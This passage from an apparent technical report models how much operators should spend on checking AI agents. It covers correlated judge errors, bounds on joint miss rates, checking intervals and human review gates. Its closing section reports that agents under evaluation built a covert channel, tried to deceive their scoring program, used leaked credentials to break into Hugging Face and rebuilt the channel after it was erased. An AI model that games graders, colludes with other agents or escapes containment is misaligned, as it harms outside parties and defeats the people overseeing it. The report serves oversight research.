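|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 9 | Almost 0% | 4.6% | 0.04% | 0.9% |

The results in the last three columns start to differ at three checks, so an operator who tests checks only in pairs can't tell the columns apart. An operator considering a third check should test all three on the same hazards.

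Kohli's nine models provide such a test. The next table compares the results with the predictions of each model of dependence when it is set to the average error rate and correlation that Kohli measured.

| Out of 1,000 items | All nine models right | All nine models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 290 | 51 |
| Independent errors | 29 | Fewer than 1 |
| Common shock | 116 | 158 |
| Difficulty varies smoothly | 288 | 47 |

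A model in which difficulty varies smoothly fits both extremes closely, while the common-shock model fits neither. So for checks that resemble these judges, the last column of the earlier table is a better guide than the common-shock column. A third check would still help, but much less than if the checks were independent.

The items that are hard for these models differ from those that are hard for people. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of the correlation. The models also shared a bias towards answering "contradiction". That wrong answer made up about half of the errors on items that all nine got wrong, although only 16.5% of the correct answers were contradictions. Similar training may make the same items hard for all the models,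 in which case the variation in difficulty itself has a common cause.

A real floor is more likely when someone is attacking the agent. An attacker can search for a planted instruction that deceives every model in a family, and more checks from that family would not stop such an attack. An operator could use the smooth model for ordinary mistakes and a common-shock model for attacks, with a separate g for each.

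### Evidence from other language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

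Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Replacing every check with a newer model may therefore lower each check's miss rate while raising the correlation between misses.

These percentages are not joint miss rates, because they leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. The percentages still matter for a check that compares an agent's answer with its own. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge makes the same mistake.

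The relevant detection rate, d, is the share of the agent's own mistakes that the check catches. If the agent and the check run on the same model, a test with hazards written by people may overstate d, because it includes hazards that the agent would never have produced.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* has the most direct experimental evidence that sharing a model strengthens the association between agents' failures. In 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program scored both. Pairs running on the same model failed together far more often than independence predicts. When at least one agent in such a pair failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the association, as it did in two other arrangements of agents. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

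Part of the 90% may come from triggering rather than a shared cause, since a bad handoff can make the second agent fail. Comparing same-model pairs with different-model pairs gives better evidence of a shared cause, because the experimenters chose which models to pair.

The paper also warns that correlation can mislead when failure rates differ. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, discussed earlier, the correlation between misses by the human testers and misses by the classifier was only about 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.14, because the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. The conditional rates are more informative. The testers were only about a third as likely to refuse a command that the classifier had let through as one it had blocked.

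The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of risks from advanced AI, lists correlated failure among agents that share a model as a known concern. But evidence from deployed systems is still limited. Kohli and Kim and colleagues studied answers to test questions, and the 18,000 missions were an experiment.

### Bounds when dependence is unknown

An operator who knows only the individual miss rates can still limit the joint rate. If two checks miss shares a and b of hazards, the share that both miss is

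at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b).

The upper limit applies when the check that misses more misses everything the other one does, and so adds nothing. The lower limit applies when the misses overlap as little as possible. These limits, called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, hold for every form of dependence.

For two checks that each miss 10%, the probability that both miss is between 0% and 10%. In the running example, the second check therefore saves between 0 and 25 cents per action. It isn't worth buying for 30 cents, however the two checks' misses are related, but whether it is worth 15 cents depends on that relationship.

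The bounds become much narrower when the operator knows which kinds of hazard each check misses. Zhao and Scherer (2026), in *The Unexpired Plan*, studied simulated robots that take computational shortcuts instead of planning every movement from scratch. Two checks look for harmful shortcuts. The plan check compares the robot's next movement with the unused part of its last full plan, and the repeat check looks for a movement that nearly copies a recent one.

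The plan check misses shortcuts that repeat the old plan, because they match it perfectly. The repeat check misses shortcuts that compute a new but faulty movement. Zhao and Scherer measured the miss rates for each kind of shortcut by inserting faulty movements into otherwise normal runs.

| Kind of shortcut | Share of shortcuts | Plan check misses | Repeat check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, under any dependence |
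|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats old output | 25% | 100% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Blends old and new output | 12% | 50% | 29% | 14.5% | 0% to 29% |
| Computes new output | 63% | 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| All kinds | 100% | 32% | 68% | 4.5% | 2.7% to 6.3% |

For two of the three kinds, one check always misses, so the joint miss rate equals the other check's miss rate. The joint miss rate is uncertain only for the blended kind, which makes up 12% of the total. Zhao and Scherer did not test whether the two checks miss independently within each kind, but the overall joint miss rate must be between 2.7% and 6.3% either way.

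The overall averages alone would have bounded the joint miss rate only between 0.2% and 32%. Treating the checks as independent and multiplying 32% by 68% would have given 22%, nearly five times the estimate in the table. Dependence lowers the joint miss rate here because each check tends to catch the shortcuts that the other misses. The estimate still relies on the measured miss rates and the mix of shortcuts.

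Bounds calculated from individual rates can also be too wide to use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* considers a pipeline that succeeds only if all its stages do. If each of four stages succeeds 75% of the time, their failures could fall in different runs and make every run fail, so the guaranteed success rate is zero.

The paper proposes measuring how often stages succeed together, then calculating the worst case consistent with those measurements and their sampling error. In one four-stage data set, increasing the number of measured quantities from ten to fourteen narrowed the range by 85.7% and raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%. The paper advises against treating the confidence interval from a standard dependence model as a guarantee, because if the model has the wrong form, more data narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

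### What different kinds of diversity can buy

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the extremes for methods of making AI systems safe. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they share every weakness. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven possible weaknesses and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses but still differ considerably. Their analysis is theoretical and gives no value for β. They recommend that researchers often favor a method with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with the same weaknesses.

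In the example with two checks, a second check of the same kind, with a 10% miss rate and a β of 0.46, leaves a joint miss rate of 4.9%. A fully independent second check would do better if it missed fewer than 49% of hazards, so a crude check that works differently can be worth more than a second copy of a good one.

Using models from different companies seems to make their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's experiment, the average correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with the best model from each of the seven companies was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than for the full panel. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step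 raised the average correlation to 0.46. By the same formula, panels of human annotators were equivalent to roughly four to six independent votes, although Kohli had to treat the annotators as interchangeable.

Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. If an agent's log omits a payment, every check that reads the log will miss it, whatever model the check uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that verifies records at public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of 3,413 records because it might have read only part of them. In 74 cases, the reading stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Two checks that received the same shortened record would both miss whatever was cut off. An operator could avoid this kind of shared failure by having one check read the bank's own record of payments instead of the agent's log.

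A different method of checking may help most. A fixed rule that matches payments to invoices shares no training with a language model, so a persuasive message can't make it approve a mismatch. Ghanem and Al-Bander assign a β of 0.05 to a combination of fixed rules and models from several companies, which would reduce the joint miss rate in the example to 1.4%. They took that value from the top of the industrial range rather than measuring it. Fixed rules also miss whatever their author did not anticipate. If the same person writes the rule and the agent's instructions, one misunderstanding can affect both.

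An operator can measure what a second check adds by testing it on hazards that the first one missed. If the first check missed 10% of 200 planted hazards, the second would be tested on about 20. If it caught ten of them, its estimated detection rate on those hazards would be 50%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out 90%, the rate expected if the second check caught 90% of all hazards and its misses were independent of the first check's.

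Testing can't confirm that extremely reliable checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that at most one hazard in a million will get past both of two checks, an operator would have to test about three million representative hazards without both checks missing any of them.

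## Deciding where and how often to check

When hazards persist, an operator can let several actions pass and then check them together, rather than applying the baseline rule to each one. Longer gaps mean fewer checks but leave each hazard in place for longer.

### Regular spacing

Suppose hazards begin at a rate of q per action, each adds a loss of ℓ in every cycle until a check finds it, and the operator checks after every k actions. The checks cost c/k per action. A hazard begins on average halfway between two checks, so it lasts about k/2 cycles and costs ℓk/2. The total cost per action is roughly

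c/k + qℓk/2,

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

k = √(2c/(qℓ)).

With c = $3, q = 0.0005 and ℓ = $100, the best interval is about 11 actions. (A hazard with a 2% chance per cycle of causing a $5,000 incident costs about $100 per cycle.)

| Actions between checks | Cost per action | Cost per run of 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.03 | $605 |
| 5 | $0.73 | $145 |
| 11 | $0.55 | $110 |
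| 22 | $0.69 | $137 |
| 50 | $1.31 | $262 |
| 200 | $5.02 | $1,003 |

The cost changes slowly near the minimum. Making the interval half or twice the best length raises the cost by only 25%, and the estimate of q must be off by a factor of four to make the interval that wrong. A rough estimate of q is therefore usually good enough.

If q rises fivefold after an incident, the best interval falls to about 5 actions. The operator should return to the longer interval once the added risk has faded. If the added risk halves every 1.4 actions, most of it will be gone before the first of these closer checks.

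The formula assumes that hazards arrive at a steady rate, cost the same in every cycle and do not trigger others. It also assumes that every check finds every hazard, that removing hazards costs nothing, and that checking 11 actions together costs no more than checking one. The last assumption is often false when a person has to read each action. Zhao and colleagues point out in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that when the cost of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, longer intervals do not reduce the total cost of checking. Only the fixed part of the cost, such as the time a reviewer needs to understand the task, belongs in c.

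Imperfect detection can shorten or lengthen the best interval, even when the average detection rate is the same. If each check finds a hazard with probability d, independently of earlier checks, the average hazard lasts k(1/d − 1/2) cycles. With d = 0.6, the best interval falls from 11 actions to about 7. But if the check always finds 60% of hazards and never finds the rest, extra checks help only with the hazards it can find, and the best interval rises to about 14 actions.

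### When a person has to find and repair the error

Much of the cost of a late check comes from finding the error and redoing the steps that followed it. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, such as booking a hotel or editing an image. The participants first checked whether the result looked right. If it did not, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first wrong one, and waited while it redid the rest. They reached the correction stage in 33 of the 40 trials. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

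The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling model. Each step has its own probability of success, and after the first error every later step counts as wrong until the user intervenes. If the user last confirmed step i and will next check step j, the expected remaining time is the sum of

- the time to confirm step j;
- the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all right, times the expected remaining time from j;
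- for each step m where the first error could be, the chance that it is there, times the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, correct step m, redo steps m to j, and finish the task from step m − 1.

A program works backward from the end of the task and, for each starting point, chooses the next check that minimizes the total. The time to correct an error does not affect the schedule, because the user must eventually correct every error.

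In one of the paper's simulations, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, redoing a step takes 10, and each step has a 9% chance of error. The interval formula gives √(2 × 10/(0.09 × 13)), or about four steps. The full model also gives about four steps for a long task. The full model is more useful when steps differ. When Zhou and colleagues made four consecutive steps less reliable than the others, the best schedule put more checks among them.

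They then compared the model's schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The model's schedule cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

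The average saving in real use would probably be smaller, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates given to the model, about a third of runs would contain none, and intermediate checks only add time to those runs. The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions. In the paper's simulations, the best randomly placed schedule used the same number of checks as the optimized one and was only slightly slower.

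The model counts only time, so it treats a wrong image filter and a deleted customer record alike if they take equally long to repair. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the redo cost to include money and risk, and leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work. Their model also assumes that users recognize errors, although participants in the first study missed an error in five of the 40 trials.

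### What changes without independence

As with linked incidents, dependence between hazards does not change the expected cost of checking at a fixed interval if the total loss is the sum of the individual losses. Dependence does matter when the operator discards all the work since the last check, because the expected cost then depends on the probability that all of that work is free of errors.

Zhao and colleagues analyze this case. Suppose a task has n steps, each with an independent chance q of error, and a perfect check after every k steps costs as much as v steps. If the check finds an error, the agent redoes all k steps. Each attempt costs k + v and succeeds with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the expected cost is

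T(k) = (n/k)·(k + v)·(1 − q)⁻ᵏ.

For small q and v, this is lowest at about k = √(v/q). The 2 in the earlier formula disappears because an error now wastes the whole interval instead of half of it on average.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, at an error rate of about 4.9% per step. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains were right. With each check counted as 0.874 steps, the rule set a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and used the equivalent of 25.2 steps on average, exactly as forecast. A program that computed the correct answer did the checking, so the experiment tests the spacing arithmetic but not a realistic check.

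The paper also gives bounds that do not require independence. If the conditional hazard at each step is between a low and a high value, whatever has happened before, then the expected cost of checking every k steps is between T(k) at the low value and T(k) at the high one. These bounds hold because conditional probabilities multiply exactly. For example, if every step has at least a 92% chance of success given the steps before it, the chance of four successes in a row is at least 0.92⁴, or about 72%, however the steps depend on one another.

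For a 16-step task with v = 1 and a conditional hazard between 2% and 8%, the bounds are as follows.

| Steps between checks | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 8 | 21.2 | 35.1 |

An operator who knows only this range for the hazard can check every four steps. This interval has the lowest worst-case cost, and when the hazard is low, its cost is at most half a step higher than that of checking every eight steps. But the range must hold after every possible history, including one with an earlier error. If one error raises the next step's hazard to 40%, the upper bound must be at least 40%, which may be too high to be useful.

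A different problem arises when a check improves the inputs to later steps. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. A check can catch an error in the input but not one that the agent has just made. The one-step rule is to run a check if it prevents more loss at that step than it costs. They prove that this rule is optimal if checks affect neither later errors nor later warning signs, so the proof does not cover checks that change the quality of later inputs.

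The mistake can be large. If each step introduces a new error with probability q and checks catch inherited errors with probability d, the share of wrong outputs in a long chain settles at

q/(q + d − q·d).

With q = 0.05 and d = 0.8, this is 6.2%. Suppose a wrong output costs $20 and a check costs $3. Under the one-step rule, each check in a pipeline with checks at every step is worth 0.95 × 0.062 × 0.8 × $20, or about 94 cents, so the operator would remove them all. After ten steps without checks, 44% of outputs would be wrong, and eventually nearly all would be. In the long run, the checks prevent almost $19 in losses per step. The one-step rule undervalues them because it assumes the inputs would stay as clean without them.

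### How the best interval depends on the run

A single checking interval for every run is a compromise between runs that need close attention and runs that do not. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, measured this with a coding agent on 300 software bugs. A second language model inspected the agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice. The researchers separated the 145 bugs the agent had fixed without a monitor from the 155 it had not.

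On bugs the agent had failed to fix in an earlier, unmonitored attempt, it succeeded 23.9% of the time with inspections every 3 steps and 14.2% with inspections every 15, a difference of 15 bugs. On the other bugs, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and longer intervals cut token use by a third. Short intervals were therefore best for the first group and long intervals for the second. An operator cannot directly set intervals this way, because the grouping depends on the result of the earlier attempt. Some of the difference between the groups also arises because the bugs in the first group were harder.

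Cadence, the paper's proposed monitor, estimates the health of the run as it proceeds. It starts by inspecting every five steps. If an inspection finds only minor problems, the monitor lets the proposed step go ahead and adds two steps to the interval, up to a maximum of 20. If it finds a serious problem, the agent must replace the step and the interval returns to five.

The fairest test of this schedule keeps the same two kinds of intervention and changes only the timing.

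| Inspection schedule | Bugs fixed | Tokens per bug, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 1.03 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 1.18 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 1.20 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 1.03 |

The adaptive schedule did much better than a fixed one that used the same number of tokens. Inspecting every three steps fixed slightly more bugs than the adaptive schedule and used 15% more tokens, but the difference in success was not statistically significant. If that difference is real, each additional fix took about 4.6 million tokens, or $4.60 at an assumed price of $1 per million, so the three-step interval is better for anyone who values a fix at more than that.

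Adapting the checking interval to the hazard rate is worth the trouble mainly when the risk is concentrated in a small, recognizable part of the work. At the best interval, the cost per action is √(2cqℓ). Suppose half of an agent's actions have a hazard rate of 0.0001 and the other half 0.0009, in long stretches that the operator can recognize. Checking every 24 actions in the safer stretches and every 8 in the riskier ones costs an average of 49 cents per action, compared with 55 cents for checking every 11 actions throughout. If instead 5% of actions have a rate of 0.0081 and the rest 0.0001, the average rate is still 0.0005 and a single interval still costs 55 cents, but separate intervals cost only 34 cents.

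### Decisions that depend on the state

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which someone makes a choice in every cycle. It specifies the possible states, the choices available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and choice, and the cost of each step. A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected cost over the long run.

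Take the clean and contaminated states again, with q = 0.0005 and a loss of $100 per contaminated cycle. In each cycle, the operator can let the run continue or pay $3 for a check that removes any hazard. If the operator could see the state, it would be best to pay only when the run was contaminated. Each hazard would then cost about $103, or 5 cents per action.

In practice the operator can't see the state directly, so this is a partially observable Markov decision process. The operator works from a belief, b, which is the probability that the run is contaminated given everything observed so far. After each action without a check, b rises to b + (1 − b)·q. If there are no warning signs, checking every 11 actions is the same as checking whenever b reaches about 0.55%.

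Under a one-step rule, a check would happen only when the expected loss in the next cycle, b × $100, exceeded $3. This occurs when b reaches 3%, after about 60 actions, and checking at that interval costs $1.55 per action instead of 55 cents. The rule leads to checking too late because it leaves out the losses that removing a hazard prevents in all the later cycles.

Now suppose a warning sign, such as an unexpected error message, appears in 30% of contaminated cycles and 1% of clean ones. By Bayes' rule, a warning changes the belief from b to

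0.3·b/(0.3·b + 0.01·(1 − b)).

One action after a check, the probability b that a hazard is present is 0.05%, and a warning raises it to 1.5%. Without warnings, b levels off at about 0.12%, because their absence is evidence that the run is clean. Leaving a hazard until the next warning costs about $333 on average, so a $3 check is worthwhile when b is above 3/333, or 0.9%. The operator should therefore check after every warning and at no other time. This policy costs about 20 cents per action, including 3 cents for checks after false warnings.

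The policy is risky if some hazards give no warning. Wang and colleagues also ran the coding agent with a monitor that stepped in only when the agent's actions matched fixed patterns, such as a loop. The monitor never stepped in on 35 (23%) of the 152 failed runs, mostly because the agent had misunderstood the bug or written a faulty fix. If 23% of hazards in the example gave no warning and the operator relied on warnings alone, those hazards would last until the end of the run, and the cost would rise from 20 cents to about $1.30 per action. Adding a scheduled check every 23 actions would cut the cost to about 41 cents.

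Acting on a detected problem is not always worth the cost. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, considers a computer that can be normal, under attack or failed, and a defender who can wait, try to stop the attack, or reset the machine. Suppose attacks begin with probability 0.1 per stage, and each stage of an attack has a 0.2 chance of succeeding. A defense stops the attack half the time, a $10 reset always works, and the attack does no other damage. Under Kreidl's formulas, defending is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about $3.44 per stage. Otherwise it is cheaper to let the attack run and reset the machine if the attack succeeds. The same reasoning might apply to an operator who can fully restore a file from a backup, but not to one whose agent could send money abroad. Journal reviewers rejected the model in 2010 as too simple,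 and Kreidl describes the manuscript as essentially unreviewed, though the formulas are easy to verify.

### A gate built from past records

An organization with detailed records of a process can estimate where an agent will need help before deploying it. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose a gate that sends a decision to a person in any of three circumstances:

- the records contain fewer than τ earlier visits to the current state, s;
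- the next step is too unpredictable, meaning that its entropy is above a limit, h;
- the average amount of money at stake is above a limit.

Entropy is 1 bit when two next steps are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. Let G(s) be 1 if the gate sends state s to a person and 0 otherwise, let D(s) be the expected number of visits to s in one case, and let T be the number of decisions in a case. If a decision costs a when the agent makes it and c when a person does, the expected cost of running a case is

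a·(average of T) + (c − a)·(sum over all states of D(s)·G(s)).

The operator then adds the loss from one wrong decision multiplied by the expected number of wrong decisions the agent makes alone. Loosening the gate reduces the cost of oversight but raises this expected loss.

Pal and Bhattacharya tested the gate on a public record of 251,734 purchase orders at a multinational company. They used the first 80% of cases to build a simple simulated agent that takes the most common next step, then tested it on the rest. A case counted as safely completed if every decision either went to a person or matched what the company had done. To predict safe completion, they multiplied the estimated chances that each decision in a case was right, as if successive decisions were independent.

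| Entropy limit | Human decisions per case | Safe completion, predicted | Safe completion, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 40.4% | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 35.4% | 45.2% |

The predictions were too low even though the agent was slightly less accurate at individual steps than expected. Right decisions tended to occur in the same cases, because an order that follows the usual route stays predictable. The independence approximation is conservative when right decisions are positively dependent, but it would be too optimistic if one right decision made the next less likely to be right.

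A conservative prediction of safety can still overstate the value of extra checks. Tightening the limit from 2.0 to 1.5 bits adds 0.76 human decisions per case, which costs $2.28 at $3 per decision. The approximation predicts that this will increase the share of safe cases by 11.6 percentage points, so the change would be worthwhile if an unsafe case cost more than about $20. The observed increase was only 6 points, which raises that threshold to $38. An operator choosing between gates should therefore base the choice on the observed differences between them.

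The data come from people and ordinary software, and a decision that differs from the record may still be correct. The calculation also assumes that the person who takes over is always right.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

False alarms lengthen the best interval between checks because they raise the average cost of a check, c. If 10% of checks produce a false alarm that costs $20, c rises from $3 to $5, and the best interval in the first example grows from 11 actions to 14.

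Requiring several approvals reduces missed errors but rejects more correct work. Suppose 5% of an agent's steps are wrong, and each check approves 20% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones. Under Zhao and colleagues' formulas, one check leaves 1.2% of accepted steps wrong, while three independent approvals leave 0.06%. But three checks also reject 27% of correct steps, so the agent needs an average of 1.44 attempts per accepted step instead of 1.16. If half of the wrong approvals come from errors that the check can never detect, three approvals leave about 0.7% of accepted steps wrong instead of 0.06%.

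Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. In the two-state example, a run of 200 actions averages about two false warnings and 0.1 hazards, so about 95% of the checks that follow warnings find nothing. These checks are still worthwhile at $3 each, provided the reviewer keeps taking them seriously.

Fatigue means that the value of a check depends on how many others the reviewer has to do. Suppose a reviewer who handles n equally risky requests in a shift catches an average share of 0.9 − 0.01·n of the incidents among them. The number caught is then proportional to

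n·(0.9 − 0.01·n),

which is highest at 45 requests. A reviewer with 60 requests catches no more incidents than one with 30. At 30 requests the average detection rate is 60%, but one more request adds only half as many catches as that rate suggests, because it also lowers the reviewer's attention to the others. The curve is an assumption, although refusals also fell sharply over a session among Anthropic's paid testers. Operators should use the detection rate measured at the workload they plan to impose, and send the riskiest requests first.

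### Choosing where to check

| Where to check | What the operator needs | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | The price, detection rate and false-alarm rate of the check | Automatic checks that cost almost nothing, or actions that are all dangerous | Too expensive for most human review, and reviewers tire |
| At fixed intervals | The average hazard rate and the loss per cycle | Hazards that persist and do damage gradually, with few warning signs | Too late for harm that follows at once |
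| Before irreversible actions | A list of those actions, and the history that led to each | Large losses that can happen only at a few recognizable points | Actions missing from the list, and hazards that have already spoiled much of the work |
| After a warning sign | How often the sign appears with and without a hazard | Signs that are much more common when something is wrong | Hazards that give no sign |
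| Over the whole run | A complete record and a way to undo the damage | Harm that depends on the combination of actions, and losses that the operator can reverse | Nothing prevents a loss during the run |

Checks before irreversible actions are often the easiest to justify, as long as they happen while stopping still helps. In the running example, suppose five of the 200 actions are payments that account for half of the $500 expected loss. Checking only those five costs $15 and prevents $200 of losses, so the total expected cost falls to $315 per run. Checking the other 195 actions would cost another $585 and prevent another $200 of losses.

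Operators can combine these options, but they should recalculate the value of each after adding another, because different options can duplicate effort by catching the same hazards. When warning signs caught 77% of hazards in the two-state example, the best interval for scheduled checks rose from 11 actions to 23.

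## Testing the finished model against recorded incidents

A finished model should at least be able to describe incidents that have already happened. A reviewer can test this in five steps:

1. Collect recorded incidents that the modeler did not use to set the parameters.
2. Replay each one by writing it as a sequence of the model's own events, and work out the probability of that sequence.
3. Compare the predicted sizes of incident clusters with the recorded sizes.
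4. Vary each dependence parameter over its plausible range.
5. Find the values at which the decision to check changes.

The worst result of a replay is that the model assigns zero probability to an incident that happened. The independent-action model does this for a leak made up entirely of permitted actions, and a model that treats every run as separate does it for an incident that spreads from one run to another. Better estimates of p cannot fix either model, because neither can represent the incident it misses.

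A replay also needs details that news stories often omit. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) recommends that incident reports state whether the agent could have finished its task within its permissions, whether it had a way to stop, and how many agents took part. It also recommends that reports describe any channel the agents shared and give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure.

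### Predicted and recorded cluster sizes

Matching the total number of incidents is weak evidence for a model, because the three models below all predict about 100 incidents in 1,000 runs of the running example. In the second, the trigger ratio λ is 0.5 and p counts every incident. In the third, 1% of runs start with a bad instruction that gives each action a 5% chance of an incident.

| Incidents in a run | Independent | Triggered, λ = 0.5 | Bad instruction in 1% of runs |
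|---|---|---|---|
| None | 905 runs | 951 runs | 990 runs |
| One | 91 | 29 | Almost none |
| Two | 5 | 9 | Almost none |
| Three or more | 0.2 | 11 | 10 |

A single run with five incidents would be strong evidence against the first model, which gives a chance of about one in 14,000 of seeing any such run in 1,000 runs. The second model predicts about four runs with at least five incidents. The second and third models predict the same number of runs with three or more incidents, so the reviewer has to compare them on runs with one or two.

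### Varying the dependence parameters

The next table gives break-even values for three decisions based on the running example.

| Decision | Parameter | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Make one $3 check in an otherwise unchecked run, when p counts every incident | Trigger ratio, λ | Check if λ is above 0.33 |
| Buy a second check for 15 cents, when each check misses 10% of incidents | Beta factor, β | Buy if β is below 0.36 |
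| Pay $2 per action for a repeated check that catches 30% of persistent hazards per attempt, on average | Share of hazards the check can never detect | Buy if the share is below 12% |

A parameter needs attention when its break-even value falls inside its plausible range. The break-even β of 0.36, for example, is within the range of 0.05 to 0.46 discussed earlier, so an operator who buys the second check without measuring β is guessing that the check is worth the money.

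The reviewer should also be suspicious when one untested parameter dominates the loss estimate. For example, if a model uses a guessed λ of 0.85, its estimate mostly reflects that guess, because the expected loss is so sensitive to λ when λ is that high. Two other warning signs are a joint miss rate that keeps shrinking as the modeler adds similar checks, and a conclusion that reverses when someone changes the rule for counting incidents.

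### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' part in the break-in from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

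In the ExploitGym evaluation, an agent must retrieve a hidden string by exploiting a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service. On July 8, one agent left a request for help there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this channel.

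The agents soon worked out how to obtain the hidden strings by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way, so they tried to find a way to deceive it. On July 10, one agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Another discovery the next day gave the agents a way into the company's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. A week later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents.

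The first decision in a replay is what to count. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, treats the whole event as one incident. An operator could instead count the 700 participating agents, or each organization whose systems they entered. Counting one intrusion with one loss L makes more sense for expected loss, because 700 agents did not do 700 times the damage of one. The number of agents is relevant to how the intrusion became possible.

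| Part of the event | Main mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents looked for help outside their tasks | Shared cause | Tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of those discussed on the channel |
| Agents joined the attack | Triggering | Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of agents on the channel after one agent's discovery |
| A request for help led to an intrusion | Several steps | Agents needed the channel, internet access, credentials and a way into the servers |
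| Earlier warnings did not prevent it | Persistent hazard | Agents had used a similar channel since May, and rebuilt it after OpenAI erased it |

**Shared causes.** Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the channel as a solved one. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal model, and all of them ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages from other agents. It describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, telling the agents how they would be scored might have removed much of the motive.

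The jump in participation is good evidence that one agent's success drew in others, but it does not give a usable λ. Wijk and colleagues base the jump on 533 agents that were already on the channel before the attack. If the 20% of them that were taking part before the discovery, about 107 agents, count as initial incidents and the rest of the 700 as triggered, λ is 0.85. If all 700 trace back to one agent, λ is 0.999. The model then predicts an average cascade of 6.5 agents in the first case and 700 in the second, but each figure is just 700 divided by the number of agents the reviewer counted as initial incidents.

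The figure of 700 also depends on how many agents were available. Nearly all the agents on the channel had joined the attack, so few were left to recruit. Then, early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they stopped.

The OpenAI incident unfolded over several steps. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the earlier channel. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, which erased the channel. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new channel by the next day.

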